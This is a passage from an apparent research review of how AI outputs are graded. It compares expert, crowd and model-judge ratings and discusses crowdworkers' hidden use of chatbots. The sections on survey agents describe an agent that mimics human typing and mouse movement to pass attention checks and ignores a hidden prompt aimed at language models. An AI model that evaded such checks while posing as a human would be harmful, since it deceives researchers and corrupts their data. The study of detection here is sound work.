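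Experts disagree too. When two of the teachers re-rated the 60 cases they had disagreed about most, one of them contradicted their own earlier rating about 20% of the time because of lapses of judgment. They settled 80% of the cases by discussing them. Some of the original disagreements came from missing background knowledge, and others from unwritten rules, such as whether slang that suits a story counts as bad grammar. Discussion can correct such errors, but one teacher could also have persuaded the other of something false. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examined ratings of classroom teaching and warned that expert labels can be very unreliable and that common measures of label quality can miss the errors. An expert score is therefore a better standard only if there is some reason besides agreement to trust it, for example if the expert points to errors in the answer that another person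 can check.

### Error marking by professional translators

Translation allows such a check because a professional can point to the wrong words. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) regraded translations from the 2020 WMT contest using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A translator reads the whole document and marks each error with a category and a severity. A minor error usually adds 1 point, a major error 5, and a passage too garbled to analyse 25, so a lower score is better. Six professionals worked on each language pair, and three of them graded each passage. For comparison, six other professionals and a group of crowdworkers rated the same passages from 0 to 6.

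Each language pair had ten translations, including two or three by people. The table shows how many pairs of translations each method ranked in the same order as the experts' error marking did. Random scores would match on about half of them. WMT did not score one of the human translations from Chinese to English, so that language pair has only 36 pairs of translations.

| Graders and method | English to German | Chinese to English |
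|---|---|---|
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| WMT's official scores | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

The official Chinese-to-English scores came from crowdworkers who compared each translation with a human reference. The crowdworkers ranked a second human translation last of nine, while both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine translation. The crowdworkers probably penalised it for differing from the reference, as a word-overlap metric would.

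Freitag and colleagues' conclusion that crowd ratings correlate poorly with expert error marking is too broad for English to German. The official scores for that pair came from researchers and translators, and actual crowdworkers using a 0–6 scale nearly matched the experts' ranking. They did so with one rater per passage, while the professionals using the same scale had three. But the crowdworkers did badly on Chinese to English, and in both language pairs their scores differed too little between translations. From the best to the worst English-to-German translation, their average fell by 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals.

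For one of the German translations, linguists had paraphrased an existing translation as freely as they could without changing the meaning. Both groups of professionals ranked it third, behind the other human translations, while the crowdworkers ranked it fifth and it came last in WMT's official scores. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. Graders who have to mark specific errors find it harder to penalise a translation merely for being unusual.

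The two groups of professionals had no members in common, so their close agreement didn't come from the taste of a single panel, though people with the same training may share preferences. Individual translators differed in severity. On Chinese to English, the most lenient gave 29% fewer error points than average and the strictest gave 26% more. These differences affected the systems about equally because each translator graded all ten translations of a document.

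### Who grades translations now

Early evidence in favour of crowdworkers came from a time when machine translation made obvious mistakes. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that this evidence may not apply to stronger systems.

WMT now mostly uses professional graders, but it still uses crowdworkers for some language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) lists the graders for each pair. Professional translators graded English to Estonian, for example, and linguists, researchers and students at Charles University graded the Czech pairs. For six pairs, including English to Russian and English to Maasai, the graders were a "paid expert crowd" from the platform Toloka, made up of bilingual native speakers of the target language with a good record there.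 Graders used full MQM for two language pairs and Error Span Annotation (ESA) for the others. In ESA, graders mark major and minor errors without categories and then give a score from 0 to 100.

WMT25 also dropped hidden quality checks of the kind GENIE used, which the organisers considered costly and unreliable. Instead, all graders for a language pair completed one task in common, so that the organisers could see who was strict or inconsistent. Across language pairs, neither grading speed nor the number of errors marked predicted how well graders agreed.

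Careful graders can still change the results a great deal. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) regraded eight English-to-Russian translations from WMT24, one by a person and seven by the top-rated systems. An in-house group of native Russian speakers with advanced English used ESA, as WMT24's graders had. Thirteen professional translators used a new form with five severity levels and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

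| Graders | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Groups of translations told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24 | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| In-house | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The last column gives the number of statistically distinct groups on the 0–100 scale. WMT24's graders could not separate seven of the eight translations. They had marked only 21% of the errors that the professionals found, while the professionals found 90% of the errors that WMT24's graders had marked. The professionals also ranked the human translation first for fluency but third for accuracy, behind two machine systems, a difference that a single score would not show.

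Finding more errors doesn't prove better judgment, because some of them may be matters of taste. The professionals found only 65% of the errors that the in-house group marked. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of grading quality and could not afford to have the same people try every method. The in-house graders also saw all eight translations together, which may have made errors easier to spot. Even so, 34 seconds seems too short for a reader to properly check a paragraph and its translation.

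Seeing several translations at once seems to help professionals as well as crowdworkers. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators grade ten English-to-Japanese translations of the same documents. Showing three at a time instead of one cut the average time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between two graders from 20 to 17 points. It also raised every system's score, in one case by more than six points, so evaluators can't compare absolute scores from the two layouts.

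WMT (2026) planned to use this side-by-side approach for its 2026 contest and to have people grade nearly all submitted systems, without first using automatic metrics to eliminate the weaker ones.

### Tasks that suit a crowd

Crowdworkers have also done well in some studies. In *Assessing Educational Quality*, Moore, Bier and Stamper (2024) had 84 workers from Mechanical Turk and Prolific apply two rubrics to 30 test questions from six school or university subjects. The Prolific workers gave the highest-quality assessments. Crowdworkers were often more accurate than GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, though the models matched them on some criteria. The study compared two crowds and three models, so it doesn't show that Prolific workers were better than experts. The workers were also judging questions rather than answers, and an outsider can notice confusing wording in a question more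 easily than a subtle factual error in an answer.

*Assessing writing quality using crowdsourced non-expert comparative judgement ratings*, by Crossley, Kim and colleagues, compared expert rubric scores for 400 essays with crowdworkers' choices between pairs of essays. The researchers considered 92% of the crowd's ratings reliable enough to use. As with the stories, the workers had something to compare each text with.

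Crowds can also come close to experts on short texts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Prolific workers labelled German-language TikTok content for hate speech. An expert agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those with unanimous labels. Disagreement among the workers therefore helped identify the items that needed an expert.

Graders may not need much expertise when the correct answer is already known. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates compared language models' answers with the correct ones. Each checked 3,600 answers in about six hours, or one every six seconds, and they agreed closely. That speed is plausible when graders only have to decide whether two short answers match.

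Workers do worse when they have to apply a specialist's concept to a conversation or a long reply. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers with trained experts on several aspects of empathy. Their median agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.33, where 1 is perfect. The workers were consistently too generous, and because they shared this error, adding more workers would not fix it.

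Even a large crowd may not reliably establish how good an AI assistant's replies are. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers rated 900 replies for how well they supported the user's agency, with about five ratings per reply. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.320. The researchers read some of the replies on which the workers and a model judge disagreed, and usually agreed with the model. They suspected that the workers lacked knowledge or time. But the researchers had designed the test, so their opinion was not an independent check.

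Length, required knowledge and the lack of a reference usually occur together, so these studies can't show how much each contributes. The side-by-side experiments suggest that a good reference can make up for some of a worker's inexperience. It can also lead workers to penalise good answers that differ from it, as in Chinese-to-English translation.

ARC-DA's answers are short, and most can be graded with only school science, so its crowd scores are more trustworthy than crowd ratings of stories or long replies.

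## Surveys and audits of AI use by crowdworkers

A score counts as human only if people gave the ratings. GENIE's ARC-DA scores date from early 2021, before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so its careless workers could not have asked a chatbot for help. Anyone who pays crowdworkers now has to allow for two kinds of AI use. A worker may ask a chatbot for help, or an AI agent, a program that operates a web browser by itself, may do the whole task in the worker's name. Researchers have measured both, but mostly in tasks where people write text or answer surveys.

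### Summaries written with a chatbot

In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked 161 Prolific workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers, a task that is tedious for people but easy for a language model. They gave no instructions about AI. They trained a classifier on summaries that workers had written before chatbots were common and on summaries by GPT-4 and ChatGPT, then used it to estimate the probability that each new summary was machine-written.

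Counting the summaries with a probability above 50% gave a machine-written share of 33.3%, and averaging the probabilities gave 35.2%. A third method corrects the count for the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier flags a fraction *t* of machine-written summaries and a fraction *f* of human ones, the true share *p* follows from the flagged share *q*:

$$q = tp + f(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

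The corrected estimate was 35.4%, with a 95% interval from 27.8% to 43.0%. The three figures agree closely, but they all depend on the same classifier. Data on the workers' copying and pasting, which the classifier did not use, provide better support. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries by workers who had pasted text and 9% of the others.

In a second experiment, the researchers divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task. Some workers got a direct request not to use AI, some got a vague request to use their own words, and some got no request. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page with copying and pasting disabled. Estimated AI use was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% with a direct request and an image. Disabling copy and paste also reduced AI use, but the vague request made no clear difference.

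These barriers may be weaker now because ChatGPT became able to read images while Veselovsky and colleagues were still writing their article. Asking workers afterwards whether they used AI is also unreliable. Speed or pasted text showed that 31 workers had used it, but only 11 of them admitted it.

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study copied or pasted on a page with an open question. One answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Copying or pasting alone doesn't prove AI use, so the 45% figure is not an estimate of how many participants used AI.

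The machine-written summaries were at least as good as the human ones and kept more of the abstracts' key terms (40.1% against 31.2%), though they were also more alike. Someone who only wants good summaries might not mind, but an evaluator who pays for human judgment isn't receiving it.

### What researchers have noticed

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had crowdsourced free-text answers, and 58 of the 100 had done so to evaluate model outputs. Forty-four had found AI-generated answers in their data.

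Those 44 relied mainly on a writing style that looked AI-generated and on unusually fast work (28 researchers each). Some noticed very fluent or generic answers (19), close similarity between workers' answers (14) or leftover formatting symbols (14). Nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI, and only five used automatic detectors. Most of these signs are useless when a worker only clicks "agree". Researchers can still measure speed, but a fast worker may be clicking at random.

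Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected AI use and 31 had taken precautions. The most common precautions were warnings (21) and attention checks (19). Ten researchers disabled copy and paste, and six added CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block automated users. Half of the ten who took no precautions didn't know what to do. After finding AI-generated answers, 25 researchers excluded them and six kept them without any special treatment.

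The survey can't show how common AI use is among workers, because a researcher who saw one suspicious answer in a thousand counts the same as one who saw five hundred. Participation was voluntary, and Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge that researchers worried about the problem were more likely to respond. They also recruited heavily from language-processing research. But some of the 56 respondents who noticed no AI use may have missed it. Nine of the 155 respondents reported using generative AI to fill in part of the survey.

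### Agents that take surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that completes surveys without human help. He gave it an invented person's age, education and income, and a memory of its earlier answers. The agent imitated human reading times and mouse movements and typed with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. When a question instructed humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the agent always typed 17.

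Westwood's experiment showed that an agent can pass the usual checks, but not how common agents are in surveys. In April 2026, Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues posted *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, an audit of 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from the other platforms. The audit itself gives a range of 11–16% for Mechanical Turk.

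Westwood, who had declined an invitation to collaborate, objected that Prolific had funded the study and had a financial stake in the result. He also said nobody could verify the result, because Prolific had not let outside researchers test the detector. In Prolific's own trial, the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the 125 came from only five agents, each run 25 times, so the trial is weak evidence of how the detector would handle an agent designed to avoid it.

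Gordon responded to the wider alarm by arguing that poor human data is the larger problem. The audit found that differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI-assisted answers. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the three chatbots the team tested did better than people on nearly every measure. The team therefore thought most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

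Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, added that giving an agent a link to a survey is much easier than maintaining a false identity on a platform that checks devices and account histories. They complained that Westwood had withheld his code, so outsiders couldn't check his claims either. Gordon co-wrote the reply. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected it.

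Other evidence also suggests that people, rather than bots, produce most of the bad data. Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, traced most bad survey data to fraudulent users outside the United States. In one of their tests, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, 96% of problematic Mechanical Turk respondents used Indian English names for pictured objects, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The team also found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker accounts. A bought account could come with a 99% approval rate, which would let the buyer get around one of GENIE's entry requirements. However, the studies date from 2018 to 2023, before browser agents were widely available, and co-author Leib Litman co-founded CloudResearch, another platform that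 sells access to survey participants.

An audit by university researchers has since answered some of Westwood's objections. For *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) made their materials public and first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept five tests that many AI agents failed but fewer than 2% of these people did. The tests used typing and pasting behavior, questions that are easier for AI than for people, instructions hidden in transparent text, and Google's reCAPTCHA. The table gives the results for four of the seven platforms audited.

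| Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Qualtrics | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 37.0% | 41.0% |

If 2.4% of people and all agents fail the tests, the correction formula gives an AI share of about 40% on Mechanical Turk and 4% on Prolific. The Prolific sample had 200 respondents, so its difference from the in-person group could be due to chance. Both shares may also be too high, because a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer or looks up an answer can fail the tests. That may explain why the figures are higher than in Prolific's audit, which looked for agents. Both audits found far higher rates on Mechanical Turk than on any other platform. I would trust that finding most, because the exact percentages depend on what each test counts.

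One expert with full knowledge of the tests built an agent that escaped detection. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Such an agent would lose money at present, but the cost of running AI has been falling quickly.

In August 2026, Amazon announced that it would permanently close Mechanical Turk on September 30, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. An evaluator repeating GENIE's grading would therefore need another platform, though this evidence suggests that the switch would not make the grading worse.

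### Ratings are harder to check than text

None of these studies measured how often workers use AI to choose a rating. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* places text-rich tasks at the highest risk. Workers have little reason to use a chatbot to rate a short ARC-DA answer, because pasting in the question and answer takes longer than reading them, and clicking at random is faster than either. A chatbot would save much more time on a two-page answer with a 20-item rubric. With an agent, workers wouldn't need to paste in the text.

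AI use is also harder to detect in ratings. The typing test alone caught 37 of the 41 Mechanical Turk respondents who failed, but GENIE's workers typed nothing. An evaluator could add a short written question, although a worker might use AI for the writing and not for the ratings, or the reverse. Response times are weak evidence. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, researchers suspected bots in a Prolific dataset because of its response times, but later accepted that these were not enough to establish it. Hidden test questions wouldn't help much either, because a language model can easily answer questions such as whether "gravity" is an example of water freezing.

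*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) provides direct evidence that AI suggestions change the labels people choose. Crowdworkers labelled text on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on a version of F1 against the majority labels of unaided workers, and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. The workers knew they were seeing suggestions, so the study doesn't show how many would seek them out. But if workers secretly consult a model, a model judge will appear to agree with people much better than it does.

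Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a way to find such workers without test questions or known answers. The evaluator first has a language model rate the same items, then looks at items to which the model gave the same rating. Within that group, a worker's score is

$$\Pr(\text{match on the same item}) - \Pr(\text{match on two different items})$$

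where a match means that the worker and a colleague chose the same rating. This is the simplest version, for yes-or-no ratings.

Suppose the model accepts 100 answers, of which only 50 are right, and two careful workers each judge 90% correctly. They match on the same answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and on two different answers 50% of the time, so each scores the difference, 0.32. A worker who copies the model accepts all 100, matches a careful worker half the time on both the same answer and different answers, and so scores zero.

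The researchers tested the full method on Prolific workers' 0-to-4 ratings of which of two model answers was better. They replaced some workers with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, chose at random or nearly always gave the most common rating. They measured success by the chance that a real worker scored above a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new method reached 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four others. Methods that only reward agreement got worse as more cheats copied GPT-4, because those cheats agreed with one another.

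The method has two drawbacks for a system like GENIE. It needs at least two ratings per answer, and GENIE collects one. It also works only where people notice something that the model misses. If 99 of the 100 accepted answers were right, the careful workers' score would fall from 0.32 to about 0.01, almost the same as the copier's. The experiments used GPT-4 and other old models on subjective questions. A current model would probably make few mistakes on school science, so the method could hardly tell careful workers from copiers on ARC-DA.

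### How machine ratings change a human score

If people would give a system an average rating of *h*, machines would give it *m*, and a share *c* of the ratings comes from machines, the expected score is

$$(1-c)h + cm = h + c(m-h)$$

Suppose 16% of ratings come from machines that rate 10 points higher than people. The score rises by 0.16 × 10, or 1.6 points. This is a bias, so more ratings of the same kind don't remove it. With a standard deviation of 0.31, as for the best ARC-DA system, the 95% interval would contain the true human score this often:

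| Ratings | Interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | ±2.1 | 69% |
| 3,200 | ±1.1 | 17% |
| 8,000 | ±0.7 | less than 1% |

The ten points are only an illustration, and the error could go the other way. Scripted bots that choose levels at random would lower a good system's score, as careless workers do. Test questions would catch many of these bots, but not a competent language model that graded slightly too high.

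Zhang, Walatka and colleagues observed a much larger shift in a real rating when they asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average on Mechanical Turk was 2.33, but it fell to 1.22 without the 41% of respondents who had failed the tests, who must therefore have averaged about 3.9. Respondents who took the survey in person averaged about 0.85. People who use AI on surveys have a motive to call it ethical, but no such motive applies to rating science answers, so this is an extreme case.

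Comparisons between systems are safer if machines supply the same share of ratings for each system and are equally generous to all of them, because the 1.6 points then cancel out. They don't cancel out if one system was graded on a platform with 16% machine ratings and another on a platform with 1%, or if machines give every answer much the same rating, which shrinks the gap between systems just as random ratings do.

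An evaluator who knows the share of ratings made by machines, but not how the machines rate, can put limits on the average human score. If the observed score is 80.8% and machines made 16% of the ratings, the human average could be between 77.1% (if the machines always gave full marks) and 96.2% (if they always gave zero). If machines made 1% of the ratings, the range narrows to 80.6% to 81.6%.

Regrading some answers under supervision would measure the bias directly, but it takes much more work than choosing a platform with few automated respondents. If two people's ratings of the same answer typically differ by 0.31, detecting a 1.6-point shift with 80% power would take about 2,900 regraded answers, more than twice the size of ARC-DA's test set.

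## Studies that check automatic metrics and model judges against human scores

To test whether an automatic score can replace a human one, researchers grade the same answers both ways and compare the results. An automatic metric can do well or badly in this test depending on whether the researchers compare scores for single answers or for whole systems.

### Single answers and system averages

The simplest measure is the share of answers on which a person and the metric give the same verdict. This can be misleading when most answers deserve the same verdict. If a person and a model judge each accept 90% of answers, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²) even if both choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

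$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, an observed agreement of 85% would give a kappa of only 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works for rating scales and more than two raters.

For graded scores, researchers often calculate the correlation between metric and human scores across answers, which is high if the metric gives higher scores to the answers that people rate higher. Correlation ignores constant errors, so an evaluator who wants an absolute score like GENIE's also needs the average difference between the metric and human scores, and the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the differences ignoring sign.

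Researchers can also average each system's scores and compare the automatic ranking of systems with the human ranking. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A tau of 0.5 means the rankings agree on 75% of pairs.

A metric can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose people accept 65% of system A's answers and 60% of system B's. Judge 1 misjudges a random 30% of each system's answers. Judge 2 errs only by accepting a fifth of B's wrong answers, perhaps because they sound confident.

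| Grader | Agreement with people on single answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 65% | 60% |
| Judge 1 | 70% | 56% | 54% |
| Judge 2 | 96% | 65% | 68% |

Judge 1 misgrades almost a third of the answers but ranks the systems correctly, because its errors affect both alike. Those errors shrink the gap between the systems from five points to two, so detecting it with 80% power would take about 9,700 answers from each system, compared with about 1,500 using human verdicts. Judge 2 agrees with people on 96% of answers but puts the wrong system first, and grading more answers would not correct its ranking.

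### Word-overlap and learned metrics

Word-overlap metrics have mostly been better at ranking similar systems than at grading single answers, as ROUGE was on GENIE. *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) found a similar pattern for medical questions. In the study, 28 systems answered 100 patients' questions about hospital stays, and three experts judged whether each of the 2,800 answers addressed the question. With clinician-written answers as references, BERTScore's ranking of the systems had a tau of 0.56 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.44 for ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words.

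A tau of 0.56 means that 22% of the pairs of systems are in the wrong order, though Soni and Demner-Fushman describe the best automatic rankings as a close match. The experts agreed only moderately on single answers, with a kappa of 0.35. Yet a ranking based on one expert rating per answer had a tau of 0.96 with a ranking based on all three ratings. The two rankings probably share some ratings, which would raise that figure, but one expert still seems to rank systems much better than BERTScore does.

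The choice of reference text mattered even more than the choice of metric. When BLEU compared the answers with sentences from the patient's record instead of the clinician's answer, its tau fell to −0.39. Many of the worst systems had rephrased the record without answering the question, so their answers shared many words with it.

### Judges with short texts and known answers

Current model judges do much better than this on short texts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models rated 501 sentences for how positive they were and 521 for how toxic. Prolific participants had rated the same sentences from 1 to 7, ten times each for sentiment and 15 times each for toxicity. The study tested each model with every combination of three prompt lengths and four numerical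 scales, which gave 120 judge designs for each task.

On average, a design's mean rating differed from the human mean by only 0.11 points. For sentiment, alpha was about 0.96 between the judges and the average human ratings, and 0.86 among the participants. For toxicity, it was between 0.91 and 0.94 for the judges and the average human ratings, and 0.68 among the participants. Averaging ten or more ratings cancels much of the individual variation, so the average is easier to match than a single person's rating. The higher alphas therefore don't show that the models were better raters than people.

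Changing the scale alone could move a judge's average score by up to 0.93 points. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, possibly because they treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as a midpoint. Scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 gave smaller errors than the coarser scales, whereas *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* found the closest agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

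No model was consistently best. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale but ninth in two others, so someone who tested only one prompt and one scale could easily choose the wrong judge. Averaging the ratings of three models reduced the deviation from the human mean by more than a third.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's second experiment was closer to ARC-DA. Each judge marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects, as right or wrong. The judges had the questions and the correct answers, and their average accuracy was 96.5%.

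That figure is probably somewhat too high. For 553 of the questions, at least 90% of the judge designs agreed, and the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth. Any mistake that most judges shared therefore counted as correct. They settled only the other 47 by hand.

Judges with similar accuracy also made different kinds of errors. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted, compared with 52.4% with the longest. If 3.5% of verdicts are wrong in both cases, the short prompt raises a system's score by about 2.2 points and the long one by about 0.2. That 2-point difference is about as large as GENIE's usual margin of error.

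These results suggest that a current model given the gold answers could grade ARC-DA well, very probably including the reworded and reversed answers that F1 scores incorrectly.

Small models that evaluators run on their own computers are less promising. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B score 300 answers from a small version of GPT-2 on a scale of 0 to 100, without a gold answer. LLaMA's scores correlated at 0.28 with the average of nine human raters and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen's correlated at 0.34 and were about 10 points too high.

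When Tiwari ran each judge three times, LLaMA gave 97.3% of the answers the same score every time, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Because the runs mostly repeat the same mistakes, averaging them removes very little of the error.

The nine human raters had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which is unusually high for ratings out of 100 that covered writing as well as facts. Tiwari doesn't say who the raters were, so it is hard to know why they agreed so closely. The judges' correlations rose to 0.59 and 0.68 on factual questions, which are the most like ARC-DA's, but were only 0.08 and 0.13 on reasoning questions.

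### Votes on chatbot answers and long answers

Agreement is lower when people choose the answer they prefer, with no gold answer to consult. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) used votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. After excluding ties, they had GPT-5.2 choose the better answer in 39,716 comparisons. It agreed with the human voter in 68.34% of them, where guessing would give 50%.

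For the 5,360 comparisons that included an older model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, agreement between GPT-5.2 and the voters rose to 72.05%. But voters had preferred the older model's answer 76% of the time, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed with them more often than GPT-5.2 did. The correlation between GPT-5.2's choices and the votes was only 0.18.

How good a judge has to be to reach 68.34% depends on the voters. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that a voter picks it with probability *a*, and that the judge independently picks it with probability *g*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

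$$\text{agreement} = ag + (1-a)(1-g)$$

Setting the agreement to 68.34% gives the judge's accuracy for different kinds of voters:

| Voter's accuracy | Agreement between two voters | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% | 73% |
| 80% | 68% | 81% |
| 70% | 58% | 96% |

The same figure could therefore come from a mediocre judge or an excellent one. Xu and Sun don't report how often two voters agree on the same comparison, so their result doesn't show which. If the judge and the voters share a bias, such as a preference for confident prose, the judge is less accurate than the table suggests.

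*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) found similar agreement for explanatory answers of several sentences. GPT-4o matched the human preference in 69.4% of comparisons, Llama-4-Scout in 68.4% and Gemini-2.5-flash in 68.3%. A simple statistical model that combined scores for nine qualities, such as completeness and coherence, also reached 68.3%. The paper's error counts imply a test set of nearly 1,400 comparisons, so chance could explain all of these differences. Giving GPT-4o definitions of the nine qualities raised its agreement by only 0.4 points.

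The human preferences in this study are also an imperfect standard. About 70% of the sampled comparisons came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the researchers counted a comment as preferred if it scored higher than an earlier one. People vote for comments for many reasons, and most voters probably never compared the two answers carefully. A judge could disagree with the votes and still be right about which answer was better.

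### Answers based on retrieved documents

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, measured how well people agreed with one another and with a model. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system writes an answer from documents found by a search engine. Each of 65 topics had three answers written by people and three by GPT-4o. Prolific workers compared pairs of answers on seven qualities, including coherence, coverage and overall quality. Five workers judged each of 1,352 pairs, producing 47,320 judgments. GPT-4o made 10,556 judgments on some of the same pairs.

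Alpha among the workers was only 0.19 at first, and rose to 0.41 after the researchers removed the quarter of workers that MACE rated least reliable. MACE relies on agreement, so removing these workers would tend to raise alpha even if they had been right.

GPT-4o's alpha with the workers' combined verdicts was between 0.00 and 0.16, depending on which quality was judged. The workers' alpha with each other was 0.41, even though a single worker's verdicts should be harder to match than combined ones. When GPT-4o saw the same pairs in the opposite order, its two sets of verdicts agreed much better, with an alpha of 0.37 to 0.90. It also tended to favour the same answer on every quality. Gienapp and colleagues suggest that it had formed a general preference instead of judging each quality separately.

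The word-overlap and learned metrics did poorly too. The researchers used the answer workers ranked highest on each topic as the gold answer, then ranked the other five with BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Correlations with the workers' ranking ranged from 0.09 to 0.34. Even when the task was only to order the best and worst answers correctly, no correlation exceeded 0.48.

Gienapp and colleagues conclude that crowdsourced comparisons are reliable and that using model judges is "concerning". Their conclusion about comparisons doesn't extend to ratings like GENIE's. When workers rated 47 answers one at a time on a four-level scale, alpha was only 0.21, even after the same correction for unreliable workers.

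The second conclusion is based on only one model, GPT-4o from 2024, which was comparing its own answers with human ones. The researchers left factual correctness out of the seven qualities because checking answers against their sources would have taken too much work. The experiment is strong evidence that GPT-4o didn't share the workers' views on style and coverage, but it can't show whether GPT-4o or the workers were better at noticing false statements.

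### One rubric or a list of criteria

An evaluator can give a model judge the whole rubric at once or ask about each criterion separately. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared these approaches on texts that experts had already graded. The texts were 235 school essays, 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialised biology questions and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a smaller version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

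The researchers tested five designs:

- The judge receives the complete rubric in one prompt and gives one score.
- A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- The judge marks each item on an existing list as met or unmet, in separate calls, and a program adds up the marks.
- A model splits a general rubric into weighted criteria, which the judge then scores.
- Software searches for a better prompt by testing variations on artificial examples.

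The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of the scale for the strongest judge and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Separate criteria" means the existing list for biology and DNA orders, and the model-made criteria for the other two.

| Texts | GPT-4.1, whole rubric | GPT-4.1, separate criteria | Haiku, whole rubric | Haiku, separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 | 26.3 | 15.5 |
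| DNA orders | 3.8 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 13.3 | 38.7 |

Using the whole rubric usually worked best. Separate criteria clearly helped only Haiku, and only on the biology questions, where the rubric was already a list of up to 22 specific points. The other two small models also did slightly better with separate criteria on those questions, though chance could explain the differences. Dev and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble handling many criteria at once.

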